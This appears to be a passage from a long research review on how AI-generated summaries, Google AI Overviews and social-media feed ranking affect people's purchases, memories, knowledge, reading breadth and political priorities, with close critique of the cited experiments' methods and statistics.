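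Such cases are rare. In the earlier version of the audit, between 3.7% and 4.0% of each model's review summaries had changed from neutral or negative to positive. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and no other summary had any effect, the average rise would be a little over one point. Even this may be too high, since many of the changes were from neutral to positive, which is milder than a complete reversal. The models more often removed praise, turning between 6% and 21% of reviews from positive to neutral. The experiment didn't include any of those summaries, but they might put some buyers off, so the average AI summary of a review could make people slightly less likely to buy.

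The reported statistics also make the purchase result look more certain than it is. The researchers report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which could not exceed 70 if each of the 70 participants had given one answer. Each participant must therefore have judged several products, and the figures imply roughly 660 judgements in all. A chi-squared test treats those judgements as independent, but someone who likes buying gadgets will tend to say yes to many of them. The gap is large enough that it would probably still be significant under a better test. The researchers used a more suitable method, a mixed-effects model, for the price result.

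The experiment does show that people act on a summary when it misrepresents its source. This isn't very surprising, since they couldn't see the original and had no reason to suspect an error. The frequency of such errors, which the audit tried to measure, therefore matters a great deal.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency*, Li, Nie and colleagues analysed data from two Chinese deal sites, Zdm and Sqkb. They estimate that AI summaries made consumers decide faster and hesitate less, by an amount that depended on the product's type and price. Deciding faster saves time if the shopper would have reached the same conclusion after reading the reviews, but it does harm if it makes the shopper miss complaints they would have found there, such as those about spare parts.

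### A wrong detail about a remembered event

A summary may also affect what people remember of something they saw themselves. Researchers from Georgetown University and the University of Washington tested this with an animated video of an accident. According to Techno-Science, participants watched a car approach a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, turn, and hit a pedestrian. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT, which named the correct sign for some participants and the wrong one for others. The researchers then asked everyone to answer from their memory of the video, not the summary.

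Of the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% identified the right sign after an accurate summary and 44.8% after a misleading one. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues demonstrated it with the same pair of signs in the 1970s, using a question rather than an AI summary to introduce the false detail.

The difference of almost 39 points combines two effects. An accurate summary can remind people of a sign they had forgotten, and a misleading one can replace a correct memory of the sign or fill a gap in memory with a wrong detail. Without a group that read a summary with no mention of the sign, we can't tell how much each effect contributed. For example, if 65% of such a group had been right, the accurate summary would have added about 19 points and the misleading one would have removed about 20.

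The answers also don't prove that anyone's memory changed. Some participants may have remembered no sign and relied on the summary as their best evidence, which is reasonable when a source is usually right. The distinction may not matter much in court, since a witness would report the wrong sign in either case.

The researchers also examined 20 summaries that ChatGPT and Gemini had written of two short videos. By their analysis, all 20 contained errors, and on average the summaries left out 51.6% of the details that the researchers considered central. Nineteen didn't mention that the car had hit the pedestrian. Two videos are too few to establish a general error rate. The faults were also mostly omissions, whereas the experiment tested a false detail that the researchers had chosen. A summary that omits the collision might leave a witness's memory of it intact, or might make the witness less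 likely to mention it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Police increasingly use generative AI in writing incident reports, as Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception of a police incident*. An officer or witness who reads such a report before giving evidence is in much the same position as the participants who read about the wrong sign.

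A smaller experiment had a weaker result. *Slip Through the Chat*, by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, tested 180 people who read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that readers of the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group, but the difference was not significant. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories, and its users were also the least confident in their memories. If the groups were equal, each had about 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the summary. The comparison still suggests that a conversation, in which a false detail can come up several times and the person responds to it, has more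 influence than a single paragraph.

### How readers can remember more and still change their minds

Accurate AI summaries can help people learn. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared how many factual questions people could answer after reading AI or human accounts of history. In the first study, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a blog post by experts at the University of Washington or a summary by GPT-4o. In the second, about 1,900 people read AI or Wikipedia accounts of the strike and the student protests. Readers of the AI versions did better in both studies, with a *d* of 0.48. If scores followed a bell curve, the average reader of an AI version would outscore about 68% of those who read the human version.

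The first study's design favoured the AI. The researchers took five facts from the blog post, gave the model the questions and answers about them, and told it to include them. The experts who wrote the blog post didn't know what would be on the test. The second study was fairer, because readers could answer its questions from any of the versions, and the AI's advantage was the same size. The researchers also made the texts similar in length, so brevity can't explain the result. They suspect the advantage came from the AI texts being easier to read, as their sentences tended to be shorter and scored better on two standard measures of readability.

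The benefit was similar for men and women and across levels of income, education and digital literacy. Among the 115 Black participants, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant, possibly only because the group was small. Participants answered the questions right after reading the text, so the study doesn't show whether they would still know more a week later.

The slanted versions also produced better recall than Wikipedia. The second study appears to be the same experiment that Shu and colleagues used to measure opinions, with the same events, four versions and number of participants. So the two papers are not independent evidence about AI summaries, but together they show that one text can both improve a group's knowledge and shift its opinions.

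These results are compatible because the two measures depend on different parts of a text. Suppose one account reads "65,000 workers stood together and stopped work" and another reads "65,000 workers stopped work and brought the city to a halt". Readers of either can answer a question about how many workers took part. But the first sentence draws attention to solidarity and the second to disruption, so the readers may still form different views of strikes. Similarly, most people in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem could presumably have repeated the numbers correctly while choosing opposite programmes.

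The recall questions covered only facts that appeared in every version, so a reader could answer them all correctly without knowing what a version left out. To detect omissions, researchers would need to ask about facts in the Wikipedia article that are missing from the AI summary. Readers of the summary would almost certainly do worse on those questions.

Clear writing may contribute to both effects, since a point that is easy to follow is easier to remember and perhaps easier to accept. Nobody has tested this with these texts. The results are group averages, so they don't show whether the readers who remembered the most were also the ones whose opinions changed.

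Better recall benefits someone choosing what to read, but a good score on a factual quiz doesn't show that a summary left the reader's judgement unchanged.

### Whether an AI label helps

Labelling a summary as AI-written is the simplest safeguard, but the evidence so far suggests that it does little. In the road sign experiment, the researchers told some participants that the summary came from an AI and others that it came from a human transcriber, although ChatGPT had written all the texts. According to Techno-Science, the AI label did not significantly reduce the influence of the wrong detail. This suggests that people trusted the AI about as much as they would a human transcriber, but the comparison doesn't show how they would react to an explicit warning that the text might contain mistakes.

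In their second study, Karell and colleagues told half of the participants whether a person or an AI had written the text. The AI versions improved recall with or without this label, and the improvement did not differ significantly between the two groups. That was good in this case, because the texts were accurate and readers who dismissed them would have learned less.

Labels on AI-altered images and videos have also failed to prevent false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), all the altered material was labelled as such, yet participants' false memories still increased significantly. The study had no unlabelled versions for comparison, so the labels may have reduced the problem without removing it.

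One likely reason for these results is that a label applies equally to every sentence. Someone who learns that an AI described the accident has no more reason to doubt the stop sign than the car or the pedestrian. Most people who open a summary want to use it, and they can't if they doubt everything in it.

More specific information seems to work better. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared traditional search with search based on a language model in two online experiments. People using the language model finished faster and were more satisfied, and when the model was right, their decisions were about as accurate as those made with traditional search. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. In the second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped them detect errors and make more accurate decisions without affecting the other outcomes. Such highlighting depends on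 software that can identify doubtful claims, and it would not reveal a complaint that the model had left out.

### Human summaries, repeated reading and time

A summary by a person would probably have had a similar effect in several of these experiments. People picked up false details from human sources long before language models existed, and an editor who described only the benefits of raw milk would presumably sway some readers too. The shopping experiment compared AI summaries with the original reviews, not with human-written summaries. The history experiment compared AI summaries with human-written ones, but it used only one model and two events, so we can't generalize from its results.

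The case for treating AI summaries differently depends more on how consistent they are and how many people read them. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default accounts of a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, also had a liberal framing. For someone who reads hundreds of summaries, random errors in tone would tend to cancel out, because some would be too favourable and others too harsh. A consistent lean might instead add up over time, or readers might notice it and adjust, as many do with a newspaper whose politics they know. An experiment in which each person reads one or two texts can't show which happens.

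The experiments on attitudes, opinions and purchases also measured their effects almost immediately. The road-sign experiment had a delay of a day or two between the video and the summary, which gave the memory of the video time to fade but didn't test how long the summary's influence lasts. How much this matters depends on the decision. A shopper often reads a summary and buys within minutes, so an effect that disappears overnight can still change the purchase, but a change in someone's view about strikes that disappears overnight is unlikely to affect a vote months later.

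None of the experiments tests a case like the missing spare parts, where a summary is accurate and fairly reflects most reviewers but omits a point a few of them made. Researchers could test this by giving one group a summary like the shopper's and another group the same summary with an extra sentence about spare parts. They could ask both groups which machine they would buy and, a week later, what they would look for in a kettle. Comparing the groups' first answers would show whether the omission changed a decision. If people who had read about spare parts were more likely to mention repairs when asked about the kettle, the extra sentence would have influenced the criteria they apply to other products.

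## Whether readers look beyond the summary

A one-sided summary does less harm if people check it, and even a fair one can narrow what they read if they stop there. Researchers can study whether people read further by recording which pages they open. On Google, most searches that produce an AI answer end without a click to another website. But in a large experiment on a newspaper's website, readers who got AI answers came across a wider range of topics than those who didn't.

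### What people click on after an AI Overview

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 distinct Google queries, and about 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

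The link between overviews and fewer clicks is a correlation, because Google decides which queries get an overview and those queries differ from the rest. Someone who types the name of their bank wants to click through to its site, and Google rarely shows an overview for that search. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound wants one fact and may leave after seeing it. Results pages with overviews would probably get fewer clicks even if the overviews had no effect.

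The researchers tried to correct for this by adjusting for the length of the query, whether it began with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and how each panellist usually behaved. The differences in clicks and ended sessions remained significant. But a query's wording only partly shows what the person wanted. The link between overviews and ending the session was also much weaker for queries that began with a question word, so some of the raw gap may come from people who ask quick questions and would have left anyway.

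The click rates may be too low. Chapekis and colleagues didn't have copies of the results pages people saw in March, so they collected the pages on 10 and 11 April and checked whether the next site each person had visited was among the links. If a result had dropped off the page by then, a click on it was counted as a visit to an unrelated site. Some pages may also have gained or lost an overview in between.

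*SearchLog* (2026), which describes a tool for recording searches in laboratory studies, points out that people can now read and use information on the results page without opening a website. Click records don't capture this reading, so someone who didn't click may still have read something.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of different queries. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. Each used a browser extension for two weeks in January or February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 went to Google's conversational AI Mode instead.

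Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose overviews the extension hid. The share of searches without any such click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. In all other searches, where the extension had nothing to hide, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66), which is good evidence that the overviews caused the drop in clicks. In a later article with revised results, Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8% and add that links inside overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks.

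The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, which is where Google put more than 80% of them. When the overview was lower down, people clicked equally often whether or not they could see it. Google chooses the position, so queries with lower overviews may also differ from those with overviews at the top. In Xu and colleagues' mock search page, a summary in the middle of the page shifted attitudes, so an overview that doesn't reduce clicks could still influence the people who read it.

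The experiment also shows what people would have read without the overview. The first search result lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search when the overview was at the top of the page and 0.23 when it was hidden. The second and third results had the next largest losses. A typical reader who stops at the overview therefore misses one popular page near the top of the list rather than a careful comparison of ten.

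Many searches would end without a click even without AI summaries. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website, but not all of these can be attributed to AI. Across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 60% had no outside click when Google worked as usual, and 50% still had none when the overviews were hidden.

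People didn't seem to miss the overviews. Over 95% of participants in the two main groups said they had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. The two groups gave similar ratings for satisfaction, the quality of information and how easy it was to find. But the researchers didn't test what anyone learned, so one group could have been better informed without either group knowing it.

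In AI Mode, people made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, and 70% of searches led to none. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many participants in that group removed the extension or found a way around it. The people who stayed may have been those who liked AI answers most.

### More topics at The Washington Post

Clicks show whether people leave the results page, but not how varied their reading is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, measured that variety with data from an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The newspaper assigned readers to one of two groups the first time they searched the site. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw an ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both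 groups searched the same archive.

The researchers used software to sort the archive into 58 topics. An article can belong partly to several of them, such as 60% to immigration and 40% to the Supreme Court. To measure how widely each person's reading was spread, they calculated an effective number of topics:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the person's reading that falls on each topic. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics has an effective number of 4. Someone who spends 70% on one topic and 10% on each of three others has an effective number of about 2.6, because topics that a person reads little about add little to the measure.

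The table shows the main results. An AI answer counts as reading in the middle column, but only the articles that people opened count in the last column.

| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answer: answers and articles | With AI answer: opened articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share of reading on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
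| Readers reached by a widely read topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |

With answers included, each person's reading covered about one more topic and depended less on the most popular ones. Readers with AI answers also consumed 69% more information on the widely read topics in the last row, which are the 14 that reached the most readers in the control group. They therefore had both more variety and more in common with one another, although one might expect more of one to mean less of the other. Lee and colleagues present this as evidence against the "filter bubble", Eli Pariser's term for the worry that personalised selection shows each person a narrow range of information and separates them from everyone else.

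Readers opened a cited article after 14% of searches, whereas Google users in the browsing study clicked a cited source in 1% of visits. They searched again after 22% of searches, compared with 10% in the control group, and they were no more likely to end their visit (21% in both groups). One reason for the difference from Google users may be that these readers were already on a news site and wanted to read news, while someone who asks Google for the boiling point of ethanol has less reason to continue.

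### How much of the gain depends on counting the answers

The effective number for opened articles was 4.61, compared with 4.58 in the control group, a difference that isn't statistically significant. So the gain in each reader's breadth comes from the AI answers, and it is real only to the extent that people read them. But the researchers count an answer as consumed as soon as it appears on screen.

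Time spent on search pages gives some indirect evidence that people read the AI answers. People shown AI answers spent 74 seconds per search on those pages, compared with 60 for the control group. At a typical speed of 240 words a minute, the extra 14 seconds is enough to read about 55 words. The answers seem to have averaged no more than about 120 words, so people may have read about half of each one, or more if they spent less time looking through the links below.

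Lee and colleagues also count an answer as equal to an article, though an article was about ten times as long. By that count, information consumption per reader rose by 82%, but the number of words in the articles people opened and the answers they saw rose by only 14%. When the researchers gave answers half the weight of articles, the gain in the effective number fell from 0.97 to 0.61.

The main analysis assigns topics to each answer by averaging the topics of the articles it cites, without using the answer's own text. If an answer about egg prices cites five articles, one each on farming, inflation, bird flu, trade and restaurants, it counts as one fifth about each, even if every sentence is about the price of eggs. An average of five articles will usually look broader than a single article, so replacing articles with answers raises the measured breadth almost automatically.

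As a check, Lee and colleagues applied their topic software to the answers themselves. The gain was much larger, at 4.22 topics, which may partly be because short texts are hard to assign to one topic. When they kept the original method but refitted the software, which produced 72 topics, the gain was only 0.32. Every version showed an increase, so the direction seems reliable for what appeared on people's screens, but the size depends heavily on how it is measured.

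The figures for individual readers also lose some of the benefit of random assignment, because they include only people who had consumed at least two articles or answers. This was 30% of readers in the control group but 61% in the treatment group, where two searches could be enough even for someone who opened no articles. The additional readers may have different interests from the people who opened two articles. The figures for each group's combined reading don't have this problem, and they also show an increase in variety, though only from 44.4 to 46.4 effective topics.

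A smaller concern is that the newspaper didn't disclose exactly how it assigned readers, and the share who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for these differences barely changed the results.

Even without counting the answers, the articles that people opened were less concentrated on the ten most popular topics (38.1% compared with 40.7%). The change is modest, but it reflects what people actively chose to read. However, slightly fewer readers opened an article on a widely read topic (35.1% compared with 36.9%), so the large rise in shared topics came from the answers.

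A reader can also see more topics but fewer viewpoints on each. If answers about tariffs, abortion and policing all left out the same side of the argument, the effective number would still rise. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), whose experiments Aral and colleagues describe, found that people asked for and consumed a narrower set of views with AI search than with ordinary search. When the AI expressed an opinion, it tended to reinforce the person's existing view.

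### Which sources the answers cite

The Washington Post experiment drew every answer from one newspaper's archive, so it can't show what happens when a system chooses among millions of websites. Aral and colleagues compared the links in Google's AI answers with those in its traditional results. The AI answers linked more often to the thousand most visited websites and less often to the rest. They cited fewer sources with high credibility ratings and more with low ones. They also cited fewer left-leaning sources and more from the centre and right. These ratings come from one database, Media Bias/Fact Check, and a rating for a whole website is weak evidence of whether a particular page is accurate.

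A shopper who wants a durable vacuum cleaner might learn most from a small repair shop's blog, the kind of site that AI answers cite less. But that blog might be ninth in the traditional results, where few people would click on it anyway. So the loss of small sites from AI answers matters most to people who search thoroughly, and they can still scroll down to the traditional results. It may matter more to everyone else later, if small sites close because too few people visit them.

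The number of links in an AI answer is a poor guide to the variety of its sources. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that the sources displayed most often in AI answers from Baidu, a Chinese search engine, were mainly parts of Baidu's own website. Five links in such an answer may all lead to pages from one company.

AI answers can also redirect attention to sites that people would seldom have reached through ordinary results. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) contrast their results for Wikipedia with a positive effect on engagement at the discussion site Reddit. They suggest that Reddit is unusual because Google's overviews often cite it, though it doesn't typically rank near the top of the ordinary results for many searches. Wikipedia already ranked high, so it had more visits to lose.

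Links may even discourage checking. In a large experiment by Li and Aral (2025), also described by Aral and colleagues, people trusted AI search results more when they included references, even if the references were wrong or invented. Hardly anyone on Google opens the cited sources, so links may reassure many readers who never check them. Some answers have no references to check. In 2025, only 50% of Google's AI answers about Covid showed references, compared with 92% of those on other subjects.

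### What people learn from links and from answers

Opening several pages takes effort, and that effort may help people learn. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic from either a language model's synthesis or ordinary web links. They report that the results support their theory that a synthesis leaves people with shallower knowledge, even when the core facts are the same, because people don't have to find and combine the sources themselves.

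In one experiment, participants learned about a topic and then wrote advice on it, which 1,501 other people evaluated without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the evaluators found the advice based on AI answers less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. These ratings are stronger evidence than a writer's own impression of having learned little.

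Karell and colleagues found that people remembered more facts from AI accounts of history than from human ones, which seems to conflict with Melumad and Yun's result. But Karell and colleagues gave everyone a finished text, and the AI texts were probably easier to follow, whereas Melumad and Yun compared reading a finished text with searching. A clear summary can help people remember specific facts better than a less clear article does, while someone who has read several pages has more to draw on when giving advice.

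Time spent could explain part of the difference. People usually finish faster with an AI answer, as Spatharioti and colleagues found, and someone who spends twice as long on a subject will probably know more about it. In daily life, many people would use the time saved for something else, which may well matter more to them than better advice on a topic they don't care about.

PsyPost points out that the participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice. People with little reason to try may be especially likely to accept a ready-made answer, but someone who has just received a diagnosis might read it and then open every link.

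### How clicks can fall while topics broaden

The results from Google and The Washington Post are compatible because counting clicks is different from counting topics. In the newspaper's experiment, every 100 readers with ordinary search made, on average, about 175 searches and opened about 175 articles. Every 100 readers with AI answers made about 226 searches and opened about 184 articles. Article opens per search were 19% lower with AI answers, similar to the fall on Google, but these readers searched more and opened more articles overall. They also saw an AI answer after most of their searches, and each answer could draw on up to five articles.

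Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in how often people searched Google, so the fall in clicks per search meant that people opened fewer outside pages in total. People could still have read about a wider range of topics, because an overview that combines several sources may mention more subjects than the one page a person would have opened. Nobody has measured this for Google the way Lee and colleagues did for the newspaper.

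The newspaper's data also suggest that the move away from popular topics probably happened because people seem to pick popular topics when they choose for themselves, while an AI answer includes something from each of the articles it cites. Lee and colleagues found no change in what people asked about or in the articles that the search system offered. But the ordinary lists of results were already more varied than what people chose to read. The ten most popular topics made up about 36% of those lists, 41% of the control group's reading and 35% of the AI answers. This comparison is rough, because the researchers had usable lists for only a minority of searches, and people also reached articles through the home page.

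If this explanation is right, AI answers broaden reading by removing a choice that people tend to make narrowly. But each topic gets only a sentence or two, and people are less likely to open the full article. The full article contains most of the details, including the kind that a summary of the vacuum cleaner reviews left out.

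## How ranking changes what people see and treat as important

A ranking system can change what people read without cutting or rewording anything. The readers in The Washington Post's experiment chose from lists that the newspaper's search software had ranked. People who open a social media feed usually don't type a search. They start at the top and stop when they have had enough, so the order influences which subjects they come across. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that a feed's algorithm can also change which political issues people consider most important.

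### How a feed ranker scores posts

Platforms change their feeds often and keep many of the details private, but a typical ranker goes through these steps when someone opens the app:

1. It gathers candidates, which are recent posts from accounts the user follows and often from other accounts too.
2. For each post, it predicts the chance that this user will respond in various ways, such as clicking, replying or viewing the post for a long time. The predictions come from a model that has learned from people's past behaviour.
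3. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen for that response.
4. It adds the results to give the post a single score.
5. It sorts the posts by score and shows the highest first.

The third and fourth steps amount to a short formula:

score = Σ *w* × *p*

Here *p* is the predicted chance of one kind of response and *w* is its weight.

Suppose a feed has five candidates. The table shows the predicted chances that one user will click, reply to or spend a long time viewing each candidate, and the scores under two sets of weights. The first set favours replies (click 1, reply 10, long view 2) and the second favours long views (click 1, reply 1, long view 10).

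| Post | Click | Reply | Long view | Score favouring replies | Score favouring long views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about crime | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.55 (1st) | 1.27 (3rd) |
| Neighbour looking for a plumber | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.95 (2nd) | 0.63 (5th) |
| Friend's holiday photos | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.90 (3rd) | 1.34 (2nd) |
| Article on hospital waiting times | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.66 (4th) | 2.01 (1st) |
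| Celebrity quiz | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.56 (5th) | 0.71 (4th) |

With the first set of weights, the user sees the crime post and then the neighbour's request. With the second, the user sees the hospital article and then the holiday photos. All five posts are still in the feed, and the predictions about the user haven't changed. But a user who reads only the top two posts will see either the crime post or the hospital article and miss the other, even though nobody at the company has decided which subject matters more.

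The code that Twitter published in spring 2023 used a formula of this kind. It gave a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, so the reply counted 27 times as much. Some weights were negative, such as the one for the chance that the user would report the post.

According to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, platforms recommend content mainly by predicted engagement, which includes views, clicks, watch time and similar responses. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) explains that because users have limited attention and platforms rely on advertising, platforms profit by promoting whatever each user is likely to engage with. But engagement is an imperfect guide to what people want, since they also reply to posts that annoy them.

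### Why position changes what people read

A post in fortieth place is still available, but few people get that far. Suppose that after each item a reader has a 90% chance of going on to the next. Everyone sees the first item, 81% reach the third and about 4% reach the thirty-first. If the first vacuum cleaner review to complain about spare parts moved from thirty-first place to third, about 19 times as many shoppers would reach it.

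The effect can be just as large on a real platform. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move certain hostile political posts further down people's feeds on X. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the posts, but people with the altered feed saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did.

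People also seem to treat a high position as a recommendation. In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University swapped the first two Google results for some participants without telling them, and they still tended to click whichever came first. McCombs and Shaw had suspected that newspaper readers also treat position as a recommendation.

The best-known experiments on search order are five studies of voting that Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in 2015, with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the early ones, Americans used a mock search engine to read about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate first, and others saw pages favouring her rival first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased order could raise the number of people who preferred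 the favoured candidate by 20% or more, for example from 50 people in 100 to 60. Most of the Americans probably knew little about Australian politics, so the effect may be smaller for candidates people already know.

Later results are mixed. In 2017, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated one of the experiments and found a shift of 39%, close to the original 37%. Warnings about the biased order made the shift smaller. In 2021, Tim Draws and colleagues gave people balanced search results on debated topics and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. The order did not affect how much people's attitudes changed. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they read. If that is right, position matters mainly because it affects what people read, and the order would have little influence on someone who reads every result.

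### What changed when X users turned the algorithm on

These search experiments measured support for a candidate or a position. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also examined which issues people considered most important. In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. "For you" used an algorithm to select and order posts, including some from accounts they didn't follow.

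This choice let the researchers run an experiment without X's cooperation. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them a small amount to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the final survey.

About three quarters of participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the study was in effect two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed turned the algorithm on, and the rest changed nothing. About half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed turned it off.

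At the end, participants ranked policy areas by priority. The researchers gave each person a score from 0 to 1 for how far these priorities matched the issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The averages were as follows:

| Feed before the experiment | Feed during the experiment | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 0.378 |
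| Chronological | Algorithmic | 0.425 |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 0.433 |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 0.443 |

Turning the algorithm on raised the average score by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). Gauthier and colleagues describe this as people being 4.7 points more likely to prioritise Republican issues, but the score isn't a yes-or-no measure and appears to rise in steps of a third. The increase is therefore about the same as if one person in seven had moved up one step and everyone else had stayed the same.

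Some opinions about current events also changed. People who turned the algorithm on were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. But they were no more likely to identify as Republicans, and affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, did not change. Celia Díaz Catalán, an outside researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), concludes that political priorities can change without party identity changing.

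This experiment is the closest thing to field evidence that ranking changes people's priorities, and so perhaps the standards by which they judge a government. Readers' existing concerns could have explained the correlation McCombs and Shaw found, but random assignment rules out that explanation here.

The experiment shows that participants' priorities shifted, but it couldn't show whether they narrowed. Participants ranked a list of issues, so one issue could move up only if another moved down. Someone who used to care about two issues and now cares about six could get the same score as before. To detect narrowing, the researchers would have needed to ask how many issues each person took into account, or whether people still recognised an important issue when they hadn't seen it in their feed.

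The experiment also tested more than the order of posts, because the algorithm both reordered the feed and added posts from accounts that the user didn't follow. Some participants ran a browser extension that collected the first 100 posts from each of their two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed. The corresponding shares were 27% and 22% for political activists, and 52% and 42% for entertainment accounts.

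In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of all posts and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, yet people's priorities moved in a conservative direction. One possible reason is that different people saw very different feeds. More than half of the political posts that Republicans and independents saw were conservative with either setting, and the shift in opinions came mainly from these two groups. The researchers caution that the sample is too small for a reliable comparison between groups.

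Walter Quattrociocchi, another researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks X's algorithm promotes whatever is highly engaging, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative, rather than favouring conservative posts as such. With a different mix of users, the same algorithm could move priorities the other way. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may also depend on the platform owner's preferences, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

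### Why turning it off did not reverse the effect

People who turned the algorithm off ended with slightly more Republican priorities than those who kept it on, but the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance. Their other political attitudes didn't change significantly either. One might expect seven weeks without the algorithm to reverse any shift in priorities caused by seven weeks with it.

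Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who turned the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Those who turned it on were also more likely to follow conservative activists. Once a person follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them.

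The researchers checked this by comparing what the chronological feed would contain for each group. It had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had turned the algorithm on than for people who had never switched, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. These figures are less certain than the survey results because they come from the minority of participants who ran the extension.

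If the explanation is right, the effect lasts partly because people still follow the same accounts, not only because their thinking has changed. Someone who unfollowed the activists might gradually return to their earlier priorities. The right to switch off personalised ranking would also do less for long-standing users than for new ones.

But the evidence for a lasting effect is indirect, because the people who turned the algorithm off were a different group from those whose priorities had just shifted. They were already using it when the study began, and nobody knows what their priorities were before they first used it. Perhaps the algorithm had changed their priorities long ago and the change lasted after they turned it off, or perhaps it had never influenced them much. People who turned the algorithm on ended with almost the same average score as those who used it throughout (0.425 and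 0.433), which fits the first possibility, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

Users of the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality, and someone who deliberately chooses a chronological feed may react differently when they lose it. In a better test, researchers would turn the algorithm on for one group, turn it off for the same people and ask about their priorities several weeks later.

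### What happened when hostile posts moved up or down

The two feeds on X differ in so many ways that Gauthier and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of any one kind of post. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind, in an experiment that *Science* published in November 2025. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in summer 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers didn't change anyone's feed for the first three.

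A large language model then checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other side. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. Such posts had made up about a tenth of what participants saw during the first three days.

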